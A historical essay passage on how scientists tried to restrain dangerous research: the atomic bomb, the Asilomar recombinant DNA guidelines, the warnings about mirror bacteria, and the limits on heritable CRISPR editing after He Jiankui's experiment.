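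One explanation for these failures is that political leaders did not take physicists seriously. The New York Review of Books reports that in 1940 US Army intelligence advised against employing Szilard and Fermi on secret work, calling Szilard "very pro-German" and Fermi a Fascist. Both had fled fascism. Churchill wrote that Bohr was close to "mortal crimes". After Oppenheimer told Truman in October 1945 that he felt he had blood on his hands, Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him at a distance. The diplomat George Kennan found the atomic scientists politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Zaidi and Dafoe accept that this mattered. They think experts can have considerable power if they understand politics, and note that physicists often reacted too late because they were outside Truman's inner circle.

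But better standing would probably not have saved international control. Zaidi and Dafoe consider its failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Stalin was set on having his own bomb. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have exposed Soviet military secrets, and he regarded that exposure as a mortal danger. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb as long as a war with the Soviet Union was possible, and wrongly expected their monopoly to last for many years. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that even well-informed and well-organised policymaking would probably have failed without very different political circumstances.

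In the 1949 dispute over the hydrogen bomb, the physicists had an official role, full access to secrets, a nearly united committee and the support of most of the responsible commissioners, but they still lost. The political climate explains this defeat better than low standing does. In 1946, less prominent physicists had won the fight over the domestic atomic energy law because a large part of Congress already agreed with them.

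But the climate does not explain everything, because Zaidi and Dafoe's argument is about an agreement that needed Stalin's consent. Truman could have warned Japan about the bomb, or waited, without asking Moscow. Nobody can tell whether a united appeal from the physicists would have changed his mind, because he never received one. Secrecy, disagreement among the physicists and Groves's control over what reached the president all helped prevent one.

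### Whether there was a race with Germany

Most of the physicists who joined the project did so because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. Germany did have a head start. It had held secret meetings on fission by April 1939, and in April 1942 its scientists showed that a reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed, about three months before the Americans did. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full bomb project. Its advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, and the war effort needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The American production programme began only late that year, so the United States spent nearly all of the project's money after Germany had made that decision.

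Ord nevertheless thinks racing was reasonable, given what the physicists knew. Germany had the industrial capacity, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb, and Hitler would have been very dangerous as the only leader with nuclear weapons. This is a good defence of starting, but a weaker defence of continuing for years without finding out whether Germany was still competing. Ord himself is surprised by how little the Allies spied on the German programme. The defence does not apply to the last months of the war, when the work continued after Germany had surrendered.

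How much harm the mistake did depends on when the bomb would otherwise have been built. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of American national income at its peak, which Congress might well have refused in peacetime. On one estimate, the project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. Without it, they might have arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, when the chances of international control could have been better. That estimate is speculative, because scientists in several countries understood fission by 1940 and one of their governments might have paid for a bomb soon after the war. If the estimate is roughly right, Frisch, Peierls, Oliphant and Lawrence bear much of the responsibility, because they convinced governments that a bomb was practical. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb, but according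 to Grace's findings his letter made little difference.

The project also spread the technology to the Soviet Union, the country its more worried members most feared racing against. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents detailed documents on the design of the plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that he and several other spies inside the Allied programmes sped up the Soviet bomb by one or two years. Soviet recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better on physicists than money did. In August 1945 the US government itself published a long account of how it had made the bomb. The bombing of Hiroshima had already shown every government that a bomb was possible, and Stalin expanded his own programme immediately afterwards.

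## Did the rules that biologists wrote for recombinant DNA last?

American officials took control of the atomic bomb because they were paying for it and had a use for it. When molecular biologists learned to combine genes from different species in the early 1970s, the government was paying for much of their work too, but no official had plans for the discovery. The biologists could therefore write the first rules themselves.

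After joining DNA from different sources, biologists usually put it into a bacterium, which copies the new genes as it multiplies and may make the proteins they encode.

### From one experiment to a worldwide pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, to other DNA and put the result into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and can make human cells in a dish look like cancer cells. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might have spread tumour genes among people. Nobody knew how likely this was. Millions of people had received early polio vaccines contaminated with SV40 and had shown no sign of harm.

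Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and called Berg to object. Berg asked other colleagues for their opinions and then postponed that part of the work (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*), although no rule required him to.

Berg could stop only his own laboratory's work, and the technique soon became much easier. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, found a simple way to splice genes and copy them in *E. coli*. Berg said that it "made it possible for anybody to do anything". According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), scientists kept telephoning Berg for materials, sometimes describing "some kind of horror experiment" whose dangers they had not considered.

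Holding the materials gave a scientist a little control. Andrew Lewis, a government virologist, had hybrid viruses that other laboratories wanted and hesitated to share them with anyone who would not agree to take precautions. James Watson, then director of Cold Spring Harbor, listed ways to force him to share them. Lewis sent the samples the next month, but he also pressed his superiors to require a written agreement from anyone who received such viruses, and they eventually did.

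Boyer described the new technique in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire. Participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote the letter, which only a slim majority wanted to publish. The Academy turned to Berg, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Watson, Cohen and Boyer, published their own letter. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee.

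Laboratories around the world complied when Berg's group asked biologists to delay some experiments until a meeting seven months later. The British Medical Research Council in effect banned the experiments, and one supplier of the enzymes that cut DNA enclosed a notice forbidding customers to use them for these experiments. Berg was asking for less than Leo Szilard, whose failed secrecy pact of 1939 would have denied physicists credit for their results for as long as the danger lasted. The biologists' delay was to last only seven months, and no biologist would fall behind the others if everyone waited.

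### The meeting at Asilomar

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Berg settled the guest list. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, counts 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers.

Some of the biologists were reluctant to call any experiment hazardous, because they feared that the pause would become a permanent ban. Others feared that governments would ban the research if scientists looked careless. Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested matching the precautions for each type of experiment to its estimated risk. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, championed another safeguard, using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

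On the third evening, the lawyers explained that scientists could be liable for accidents, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish the rules themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the next day only four or five people voted against it. One was Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the pause but now wanted to end it without detailed restrictions. Cohen also voted no, saying he could not support a statement whose final wording he had not seen.

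The summary statement of the Asilomar Conference sorted experiments into four levels of risk. At the lowest level, scientists had to wear laboratory coats and not eat or smoke at work. At the highest, they needed airlocks, filtered air and a shower on the way out. They were to put off a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The biologists wanted precautions to be strictest at first and to change as evidence came in.

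### Containment and grant money

An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the conference, then spent more than a year turning it into detailed guidelines. One 1975 draft weakened the rules so much that Berg and others who had been at Asilomar objected, and 48 biologists signed a joint protest. Many of the scientists doing the research were asking for tighter limits on it, and the committee tightened the draft. When NIH (1976) announced the finished guidelines on 23 June, it noted that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

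The guidelines combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, which meant ordinary good practice, to P4, a sealed facility of the kind that laboratories used for the most dangerous germs. Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK2, a weakened strain that had almost no chance of surviving outside, and EK3, a weakened strain that had also passed tests in animals. The riskier the source of the DNA seemed, the more of both a scientist needed. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, gives the requirements for putting a mixture of DNA fragments into *E. coli*, including these:

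| Source of the DNA | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Harmless plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Primates | P3, or P4 | EK3 with P3, or EK2 with P4 |

Scientists could drop one containment level if they first purified a single piece of DNA and showed that it contained no harmful genes. Primate DNA was the most restricted because it might contain hidden viruses that could infect people. In January 1977 nobody had yet submitted an EK3 strain for approval, so work with primate DNA was possible only in the few P4 laboratories. The guidelines also banned some experiments, including any deliberate release of an altered organism into the environment.

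NIH had no legal power to regulate anyone, but it could withhold funding. Grant applicants had to estimate the hazards of their experiments, describe their precautions and certify that they had suitable facilities. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, among others, applied the same rules to the researchers they funded. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes compliance to both professional obligation and fear of losing NIH funding.

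Government funding kept the rules in place as scientists became less willing to follow them voluntarily. Fredrickson, who became director of NIH in July 1975, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by the time he issued the guidelines, the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". A colleague warned him that researchers were close to mutiny. The biologists' self-governance lasted about two years without an enforcer, and might not have lasted a third year. But enforcing the rules through federal funding had two weaknesses. NIH was regulating research that it also wanted to promote, which the biochemist Erwin Chargaff called a conflict of interest. And companies that took no federal money could ignore the rules.

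### Questions and people left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by limiting it to laboratory hazards. That excluded biological weapons, changes to human genes, and whether anyone should do such research at all. Mertz had worried about engineering people from the start, and similar questions returned decades later with gene editing. Biological weapons seemed less urgent in 1975 because the United States and the Soviet Union had recently agreed to a treaty banning them. It later emerged that the Soviet Union had secretly continued to develop them with the help of genetic engineering, which rules about airlocks and weakened bacteria could not prevent.

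The biologists addressed commerce mainly through rules for large-scale work. They recommended stricter containment for it, and put off experiments using more than ten litres of culture if the product might be harmful. They did not settle who should own the technique or profit from it. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech the next year.

The conference's guest list was narrow too. Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist who belonged to the activist group Science for the People, was invited but couldn't come. He suggested a younger member, but the organisers declined because they wanted senior scientists. Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that biologists could not wisely regulate this work alone, but the letter was never formally discussed at the conference.

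Keeping the group small also made the rules technically worse. Few participants knew much about infectious disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked one panel's members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. Anderson and a colleague also presented evidence that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria. A 1977 workshop reached similarly reassuring conclusions. Fredrickson later wrote that infection experts would have had a better sense of how improbable an epidemic was.

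### What Cambridge added

On the evening NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a recombinant DNA laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university, wanted to ban the work. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that in July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. The council also set up a board of residents to study the risks. The City of Cambridge lists a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor among its members. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony, visited laboratories and staged a debate between Baltimore and a Nobel laureate who opposed the research.

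The board did not recommend a ban. In February 1977 the council voted 9 to 0 for an ordinance based on its advice, and The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* notes that even Vellucci voted for it. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) began by adopting the NIH guidelines and then went further:

- It covered every experiment in the city, whoever paid for it, and set a fine of $200 a day for violations. The health commissioner could also close the laboratory.
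- It banned any experiment that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment.
- Laboratories had to test their altered bacteria for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to detect whether any were living in their workers' intestines.
- A city committee could inspect laboratories. If NIH later lowered the containment level for an experiment, the committee had to approve the change before anyone in Cambridge could use it.

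Aidinoff and Kaiser's essay in Issues in Science and Technology understates the biologists' part, since the residents' rules rested on a technical scheme that biologists had designed. But the residents gave those rules the force of law, extended them to companies and made them harder to loosen, none of which the biologists had done. The ordinance did not drive the industry away, and so many biotechnology companies grew up in Cambridge that it became known as Genetown.

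### The bills in Congress

A committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that only a new law could extend the guidelines to all American laboratories. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills. One, from Representative Richard Ottinger, proposed imprisonment and fines of up to $50,000. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories.

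Berg and many of his colleagues fought the bills. In February 1977 Fredrickson invited leading scientists to NIH to read the proposed penalties, and he writes that "the last traces of their indifference" were gone within weeks. Berg told Congress that controlling the content and methods of research would discourage young scientists. Kennedy dropped his own bill in October, which The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) credits to the scientists' campaign. The student newspaper also described pressure on academics who disagreed. Ursula Goodenough, a Harvard biologist, withdrew from the controversy because "I didn't want to lay my head on this particular block". The next year, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, Harvard lobbied for a clause that would have let federal rules override stricter local ones like those in Cambridge.

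It is hard to say how much the lobbying achieved. The National Library of Medicine attributes the bills' failure to divisions within Congress, where some members wanted heavy penalties and others trusted scientists or local governments. The evidence was also moving in the scientists' favour, and by February 1978 Berg could point to more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. Still, the biologists had more influence on this decision than physicists had over the use of the bomb. They used it to prevent a law, whereas physicists had gone to Congress in 1945 to get one.

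### Loosening the rules

NIH issued its first major revision of the guidelines in December 1978, exempting many experiments and reducing the precautions for others. In January 1980 it moved nearly all the remaining work to the lowest level of concern, and by then it was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects. According to Distillations, the guidelines became voluntary in 1981. That seems wrong, or true only briefly, because the 1994 edition of NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* was to stay in effect until further notice, and the National Library of Medicine describes the rules as still in force decades after Asilomar.

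The 1978 revision also brought in more outsiders. Joseph Califano, the health secretary, took over appointments to the NIH advisory committee and enlarged it to 25 members, about a third of them non-scientists. Fredrickson had feared that lay members would not grasp the science, but came to think that they calmed the politics. Califano also had the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve a private company's recombinant DNA product only if the company had followed the guidelines. This gave the government more leverage than grants did, since no company could sell a drug without the agency's approval.

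As ordinary gene splicing came to seem safe, NIH's recombinant DNA committee turned to experiments on patients. In 1990 it was considering whether to let doctors insert a marker gene into people with cancer. Six years later NIH proposed to abolish the committee (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Research*, 1996). The agency kept it but took away its power to approve individual gene-therapy trials, and in 2019 replaced it with a committee that advises on new biotechnologies more generally.

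The procedure for making rules outlasted a change of directors and the arrival of a large industry, but most of the original restrictions were gone within five years. The scientists at Asilomar had planned to start with strict precautions and loosen them if the danger turned out to be small.

### Restraint, self-interest or luck

Berg's admirers see Asilomar as a model of responsible science. He and his colleagues gave up experiments they badly wanted to do, before anyone was hurt or any politician had noticed. Baltimore, who set aside his own polio research, still thought decades later that things would have gone much worse if they had not acted.

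Others see the conference as a way to keep lawmakers out, and some evidence supports them. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg warned at Asilomar that strict recommendations might turn into legislation, and Berg later counted avoiding stringent government regulation among the conference's successes. That motive cannot explain why Berg postponed his experiment in 1971, when no one was proposing a law, but it explains the lobbying of 1977 much better. The same people may have worried first about the hazard and then, as their estimate of it fell, about Congress.

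Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, criticise the biologists' method more than their motives. They argue that when the people developing a technology meet first and decide which questions count, the public and its regulators can only react. Participants at a 25th-anniversary meeting, including many of the original organisers, agreed that the old model no longer suited new technologies. Opinion had become too polarised for consensus, disputes over genetically modified food had shown that assurances about containment did not satisfy people, and many scientists now had commercial interests in the outcome.

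Luck matters most for judging whether such rules would last elsewhere. No new epidemic has come from recombinant DNA. But if the danger was always small, the absence of accidents is weak evidence of how well the containment worked, and the rules never faced a severe test. They became easier to follow each year, and scientists had to give up valuable experiments for only a short time. If the early studies had shown a serious hazard, biologists would have had to keep the most restrictive rules just as companies were discovering how much money the technique could make.

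The rules may also have helped the technology spread. It spread mainly because Cohen and Boyer's method let ordinary laboratories do what only a few had managed before. But Fredrickson expected cities to restrict or ban the research if federal standards did not appear quickly, and he issued the guidelines partly to protect scientists' freedom to continue. Anyone who thought the technology was too dangerous to develop would see that as a drawback of the scientists' success.

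### Mirror-image bacteria

Biologists are now attempting restraint at a much earlier stage, with mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might fail to stop it.

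In December 2024 a group of scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", including humans (quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*). They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, however secure the laboratory, and that funders refuse to support such work. This is stricter than Asilomar, which allowed most experiments to go ahead with enough containment. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, many of the researchers who had been working towards mirror life signed the *Science* article after discussing the risks.

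Participants at the 2025 Spirit of Asilomar conference, held for the 50th anniversary, signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

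Not everyone accepts the warning. The American Association of Immunologists reported one immunologist's complaint that the warning included too little about how immune systems might respond and which drugs might work (AAI 2025). Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, thinks a broad moratorium on early research is premature. These molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones and could make useful drugs, so meetings in Manchester and at the US National Academies in September 2025 discussed where to set limits on the research.

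Researchers have given up little so far by holding back, because nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium. Some scientists think it is more than ten years away, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. A Think Global Health article says its writers know of no scientist who still has the long-term goal of creating mirror life. But work continues on mirror proteins and on building ordinary cells from scratch, and together these could supply most of what someone would need to make a mirror bacterium. The United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, BBC Science Focus reports. A month later, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* found scientists still divided over how seriously to take the danger. If the work becomes practical, funders could refuse grants for it, as NIH could in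 1976, but that would not stop a company or a government with its own money.

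## Did the CRISPR pioneers' limits hold?

The inventors of the gene-editing tool CRISPR tried to limit its use when laboratories around the world were already using it. Their task was harder than that of the biologists now asking colleagues not to make mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet.

### Cheap editing and inherited changes

CRISPR is a defence that bacteria use against viruses. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna of the University of California, Berkeley, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues turned it into a tool. A short strand of RNA guides a protein called Cas9 to a matching stretch of DNA, which the protein cuts. When the cell repairs the cut, it often makes a small mistake that disables the gene, but scientists can also supply a sequence for the cell to copy.

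Scientists using older editing tools had to engineer a new protein for every target. CRISPR users keep the same protein and change only the RNA, which is cheap to make, so an ordinary molecular biology laboratory can edit almost any gene. The pioneers also shared their materials freely. The Broad Institute, a research centre of MIT and Harvard that owns important CRISPR patents, does not require a written licence from academic researchers. According to its *Information about licensing CRISPR systems, including for clinical use*, the repository Addgene has shared more than 75,000 plasmids and reagents since 2013. This sped up medical research, but it left the pioneers unable to restrict CRISPR's use by withholding materials.

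Most CRISPR treatments edit somatic cells, such as blood or liver cells, whose DNA patients do not pass on to their children. In heritable editing, also called germline editing, scientists change eggs, sperm or an early embryo, so any resulting child can pass the change on. The pioneers accepted embryo editing for research but wanted to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

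Such a pregnancy would be risky partly because CRISPR may edit some of an embryo's cells and miss others. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, as Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains, so a good result does not show that the remaining cells are sound.

### Napa and the first summit

Doudna called a meeting in Napa, California, on 24 January 2015, modelled on Asilomar. Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had organised Asilomar, attended. The Center for Genetics and Society notes that the meeting was closed to the public, although its purpose was to start a public debate. There was some urgency because, according to *Emerging ethical perspectives*, the group knew that Chinese scientists were about to publish the first experiments on human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies.

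In March, *Science* published the group's recommendations, for which the Innovative Genomics Institute lists 18 authors. The group strongly discouraged any attempt to edit the human germline in patients, even in countries where the law might permit it, and called for a larger international meeting. It didn't say how long this restraint should last and had no way to enforce it, though some later accounts call it a moratorium.

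The Napa recommendations required little sacrifice from the pioneers. Doudna had co-founded two CRISPR companies, and several other authors had commercial interests in gene editing. Their companies did not need heritable editing, and a scandal over edited babies could have turned the public against the somatic treatments that some of them hoped to sell. Doudna's concern may still have been sincere. Xconomy's *In New Gene-Editing World, Doudna Applies Both Brake and Gas Pedal* describes her as extremely worried that people would soon use the tool to improve looks and intelligence. But the recommendations are weak evidence that the pioneers would have accepted a limit on profitable work.

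The scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China hosted the larger meeting in Washington that December. The organisers' statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), said it would be irresponsible to use germline editing in patients "unless and until" scientists had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. Regulators would also have to oversee it. No proposed use met these conditions, but the organisers wanted to revisit the matter regularly. They acknowledged that each nation had the authority to regulate what happened within its borders.

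In under a year, Doudna and her colleagues helped turn a private worry into an international position. Their influence came from their public standing, and nobody gained the power to stop an experiment.

### He Jiankui's experiment

In June 2017 He Jiankui, a 33-year-old biophysicist in Shenzhen, met two couples to discuss an experiment that no researcher had dared to conduct (Cohen, 2019, *The Untold Story of the 'Circle of Trust'*). The men had HIV and the women did not. He Jiankui planned to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, in embryos that the couples would then try to bring to term.

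In March 2017, according to GEN, He Jiankui submitted a hospital ethics statement that cited a US National Academies committee's report as justification for editing CCR5. According to *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, the committee had concluded the month before that heritable editing was impermissible for now but might eventually be justified for certain medical purposes. *Ethics assessment in research proposals adopting CRISPR technology* also treats the report as a kind of permission. It describes the American academies as having given the "go ahead", provided that scientists met numerous conditions, including that no other treatment was available.

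The experiment clearly failed that condition, because doctors already had ways to keep a father with HIV from infecting his child. It also lacked the broad agreement that the 2015 organisers had asked for. The guidance therefore did not permit He Jiankui's experiment, but it left scientists to judge for themselves whether they had met its conditions, and no international body was responsible for checking.

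Many people could have raised the alarm. Cohen reports that a public relations specialist hired by He Jiankui later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what was happening. They included leading scientists in China and the United States, business executives and at least one Chinese politician (RNZ, 2019). Matthew Porteus, a gene-editing researcher at Stanford, berated He Jiankui and later regretted not alerting other experts. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate at the University of Massachusetts, heard about the pregnancy in April 2018. According to Newser, Mello replied that the experiment was risking the child's health and wrote, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this", but remained an adviser to He Jiankui's biotech company.

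These scientists had access to He Jiankui, who sought them out, but their objections had no effect because he did not need their help or consent. Kofler (2019) reports in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* that some later defended their silence by saying they had been unsure of his intentions. They also had no obvious place to report him.

News of gene-edited twin girls broke in November 2018, as scientists were gathering in Hong Kong for the second international summit. Doudna met He Jiankui, who had led the experiment, in a hotel lobby that morning. She recalled that he asked whether he should mention the babies in his talk, and that "he seemed so naïve" (quoted in Greely, in *Henry T Greely on He Jiankui's CRISPR babies*). More than 100 Chinese scientists and scholars soon signed a statement denouncing the experiment.

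On 30 December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* explains that the crime was illegal medical practice, since none of the three had a doctor's licence. The court also found that they had knowingly broken Chinese rules on assisted reproduction, but those rules had been too weak to deter them. China has since made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo.

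### The dispute over a moratorium

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit again considered clinical trials too risky. But they added that it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway toward such trials", meaning the steps for moving from the laboratory to patients (quoted in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*).

In March 2019 a group of 18 scientists and ethicists responded in *Nature* by calling for a moratorium. The group included Charpentier, Berg, and Eric Lander and Feng Zhang of the Broad Institute. They wanted governments to pledge not to allow any clinical use of germline editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice, justified the decision openly and established broad agreement among its people.

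Doudna declined to sign the proposal for a moratorium. She thought it mostly repeated what scientists had been saying for years, and she preferred strict regulation to a moratorium that might last indefinitely and offered no route to responsible use. Baltimore, who chaired the Hong Kong summit, also disliked the idea of a rule that might be hard to change as the science advanced.

Supporters of the moratorium and supporters of the pathway agreed that nobody should yet implant an edited embryo, but they disagreed about what should come first. The moratorium would require a government to decide in public that it wanted heritable editing before anyone could try it. The pathway would start with scientists setting the technical standards for a trial. A clear pathway might persuade ambitious researchers to wait, but He Jiankui had already treated a list of conditions as permission, which is a good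 reason to want the public decision first.

The World Health Organization's expert committee tried to address the weakness that the 60 confidants had exposed. Its 2021 governance framework recommended an international registry of gene-editing research and a confidential way to report experiments that seemed illegal or unethical. It also asked countries to cooperate so that scientists could not escape strict rules by moving. The WHO could not enforce any of these recommendations. In London in 2023, the organisers of the third summit again found both the evidence on safety and the public debate insufficient.

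### Clauses in patent licences

Patents gave some of the pioneers a means of control that did not depend on a summit. When the Broad Institute licensed its CRISPR patents to Editas Medicine in 2014 for human treatments, Editas agreed not to modify human germ cells or embryos. In 2016 the institute licensed them to the seed company Monsanto on the condition that it not make gene drives, tobacco products, or sterile seeds that farmers would have to buy again every year.

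Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues (2017), in *The rise of the ethical license*, recommend ethical restrictions in patent licences because a patent owner can act without waiting for a consensus and can sue a customer who breaks the agreement. The Broad Institute and the University of California disputed who owned CRISPR, but they did not compete by offering looser terms on embryos. A licence from Caribou, a company Doudna co-founded, also excludes human germline editing and gene drives.

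An animal normally passes a particular copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it, which could spread an altered gene through a wild population or even drive a species to extinction. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who proposed building gene drives with CRISPR, planned to enforce patents against academics who used the technology without disclosing their research plans and the safety and ethical issues involved.

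A clause on embryo editing binds the company that signs it. If the company breaks it, the patent owner can sue and may be able to end the licence. The owner can also sue people who never signed, for infringement, in any country where the patent is in force. Lawsuits are little use against a scientist who works in secret or in a country where the owner has no patent, and a court may act too late, after a child has been born. The clauses therefore put most pressure on companies that want to raise money and sell a service openly.

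Academic laboratories do not have to sign an ethical clause, because the Broad Institute tells them that they need no written licence for research. The institute can also change its restrictions on everyone else, which its *Principles for disseminating scientific innovations* ties to "current scientific knowledge and societal consensus". Guerrini and colleagues warn that ethical clauses make a licence less valuable, and that some patent owners might prefer to sell the right to edit embryos.

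All such clauses lapse when the patents expire, normally twenty years after filing. Scientists applied for the first CRISPR patents in 2012 and 2013, so these should expire around 2033. Patents on base editing and prime editing, newer methods that change DNA without cutting both strands, will last somewhat longer. Guerrini and colleagues see the time limit as an advantage because it gives society a long but definite period to make its own rules.

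### The companies that want to edit embryos

In May 2025 the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, its international counterpart and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. They estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would take much more than a decade. Like the Napa authors, many of their members work on somatic treatments and would lose little from a moratorium.

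A few start-ups have the opposite incentive, because edited embryos are their intended product:

- Bootstrap Bio, in California, hoped to prevent inherited diseases and also advertised "smart genes". It stopped operating in late 2025.
- Manhattan Genomics, which its co-founder Cathy Tie first called the Manhattan Project, closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders.
- Origin Genomics, Tie's next company, is testing methods of repairing defective genes in New York, as Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports. It has promised to work only in the United States.
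- Preventive has raised $30 million, according to Fortune (2025). Its investors include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, who is married to Sam Altman of OpenAI. Lucas Harrington, one of its founders, trained in Doudna's laboratory.

Preventive's team also includes one of the inventors of prime editing. The Broad Institute controls the licensing of that method and forbids its use for germline modification. Holding the patent therefore gives more influence here than having built the tool, since even an inventor may need the institute's permission to use it in embryos.

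The market for preventing disease may be too small for these companies. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can already use IVF and choose an embryo that doesn't have the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who are almost certain to pass one on. A company that wants more customers has to offer editing to people who could use embryo screening instead, or sell enhancement.

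Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, argued for enhancement at a meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley in June 2025. He said that disease prevention offered little benefit and that nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies. His examples came from a list of gene variants that the Harvard geneticist George Church had compiled. Church, who spoke at the meeting by video, had co-written the Napa recommendations. Intelligence depends on so many genes that experts doubt editing could raise it much, but a company might find buyers anyway.

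The technology has improved. In 2026, researchers used base editing to correct harmful gene variants in human embryos with fairly high efficiency. One of them worked for the company Nucleus Genomics, yet the team wrote that clinical use "remains premature" (quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society). A journalist whose column the center reproduces has heard from scientists who privately want looser limits but are mostly too timid to say so publicly.

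### How much of the restraint comes from law

Three children are known to have been born from heritable editing, all from one project. He Jiankui says they are healthy, but Zimmer (2026) notes that nobody has independently evaluated their condition. So few births in the decade since the first summit, with such a cheap tool, might suggest that the scientists' norm works, or the count may be incomplete. The world learned about He Jiankui's work partly because he wanted publicity, and a clinic that wanted secrecy could have kept quiet.

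Scientists also had reasons unrelated to Napa to hold back from editing embryos. Nobody can be sure that an edited embryo is sound, and few couples need one. In many countries, the law already prohibited it. *Human Germline Interventions* (Hildt, 2016) cites a 1997 Council of Europe convention that prohibits interventions meant to change the genes of a person's descendants. The convention predates CRISPR by fifteen years, so the pioneers can't take credit for it. Fortune counts 70 countries where embryo editing is illegal or blocked by funding restrictions.

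Each year for about a decade, the US Congress has added a paragraph of roughly 100 words to its spending bill to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. The start-ups' plans suggest that this law matters more to them than their colleagues' disapproval, because the plans would change or avoid the law without winning over other scientists. Manhattan Genomics campaigned to revise the paragraph. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, and Berry suggested implanting edited embryos abroad, which he thought a well-funded team could do in one to two years.

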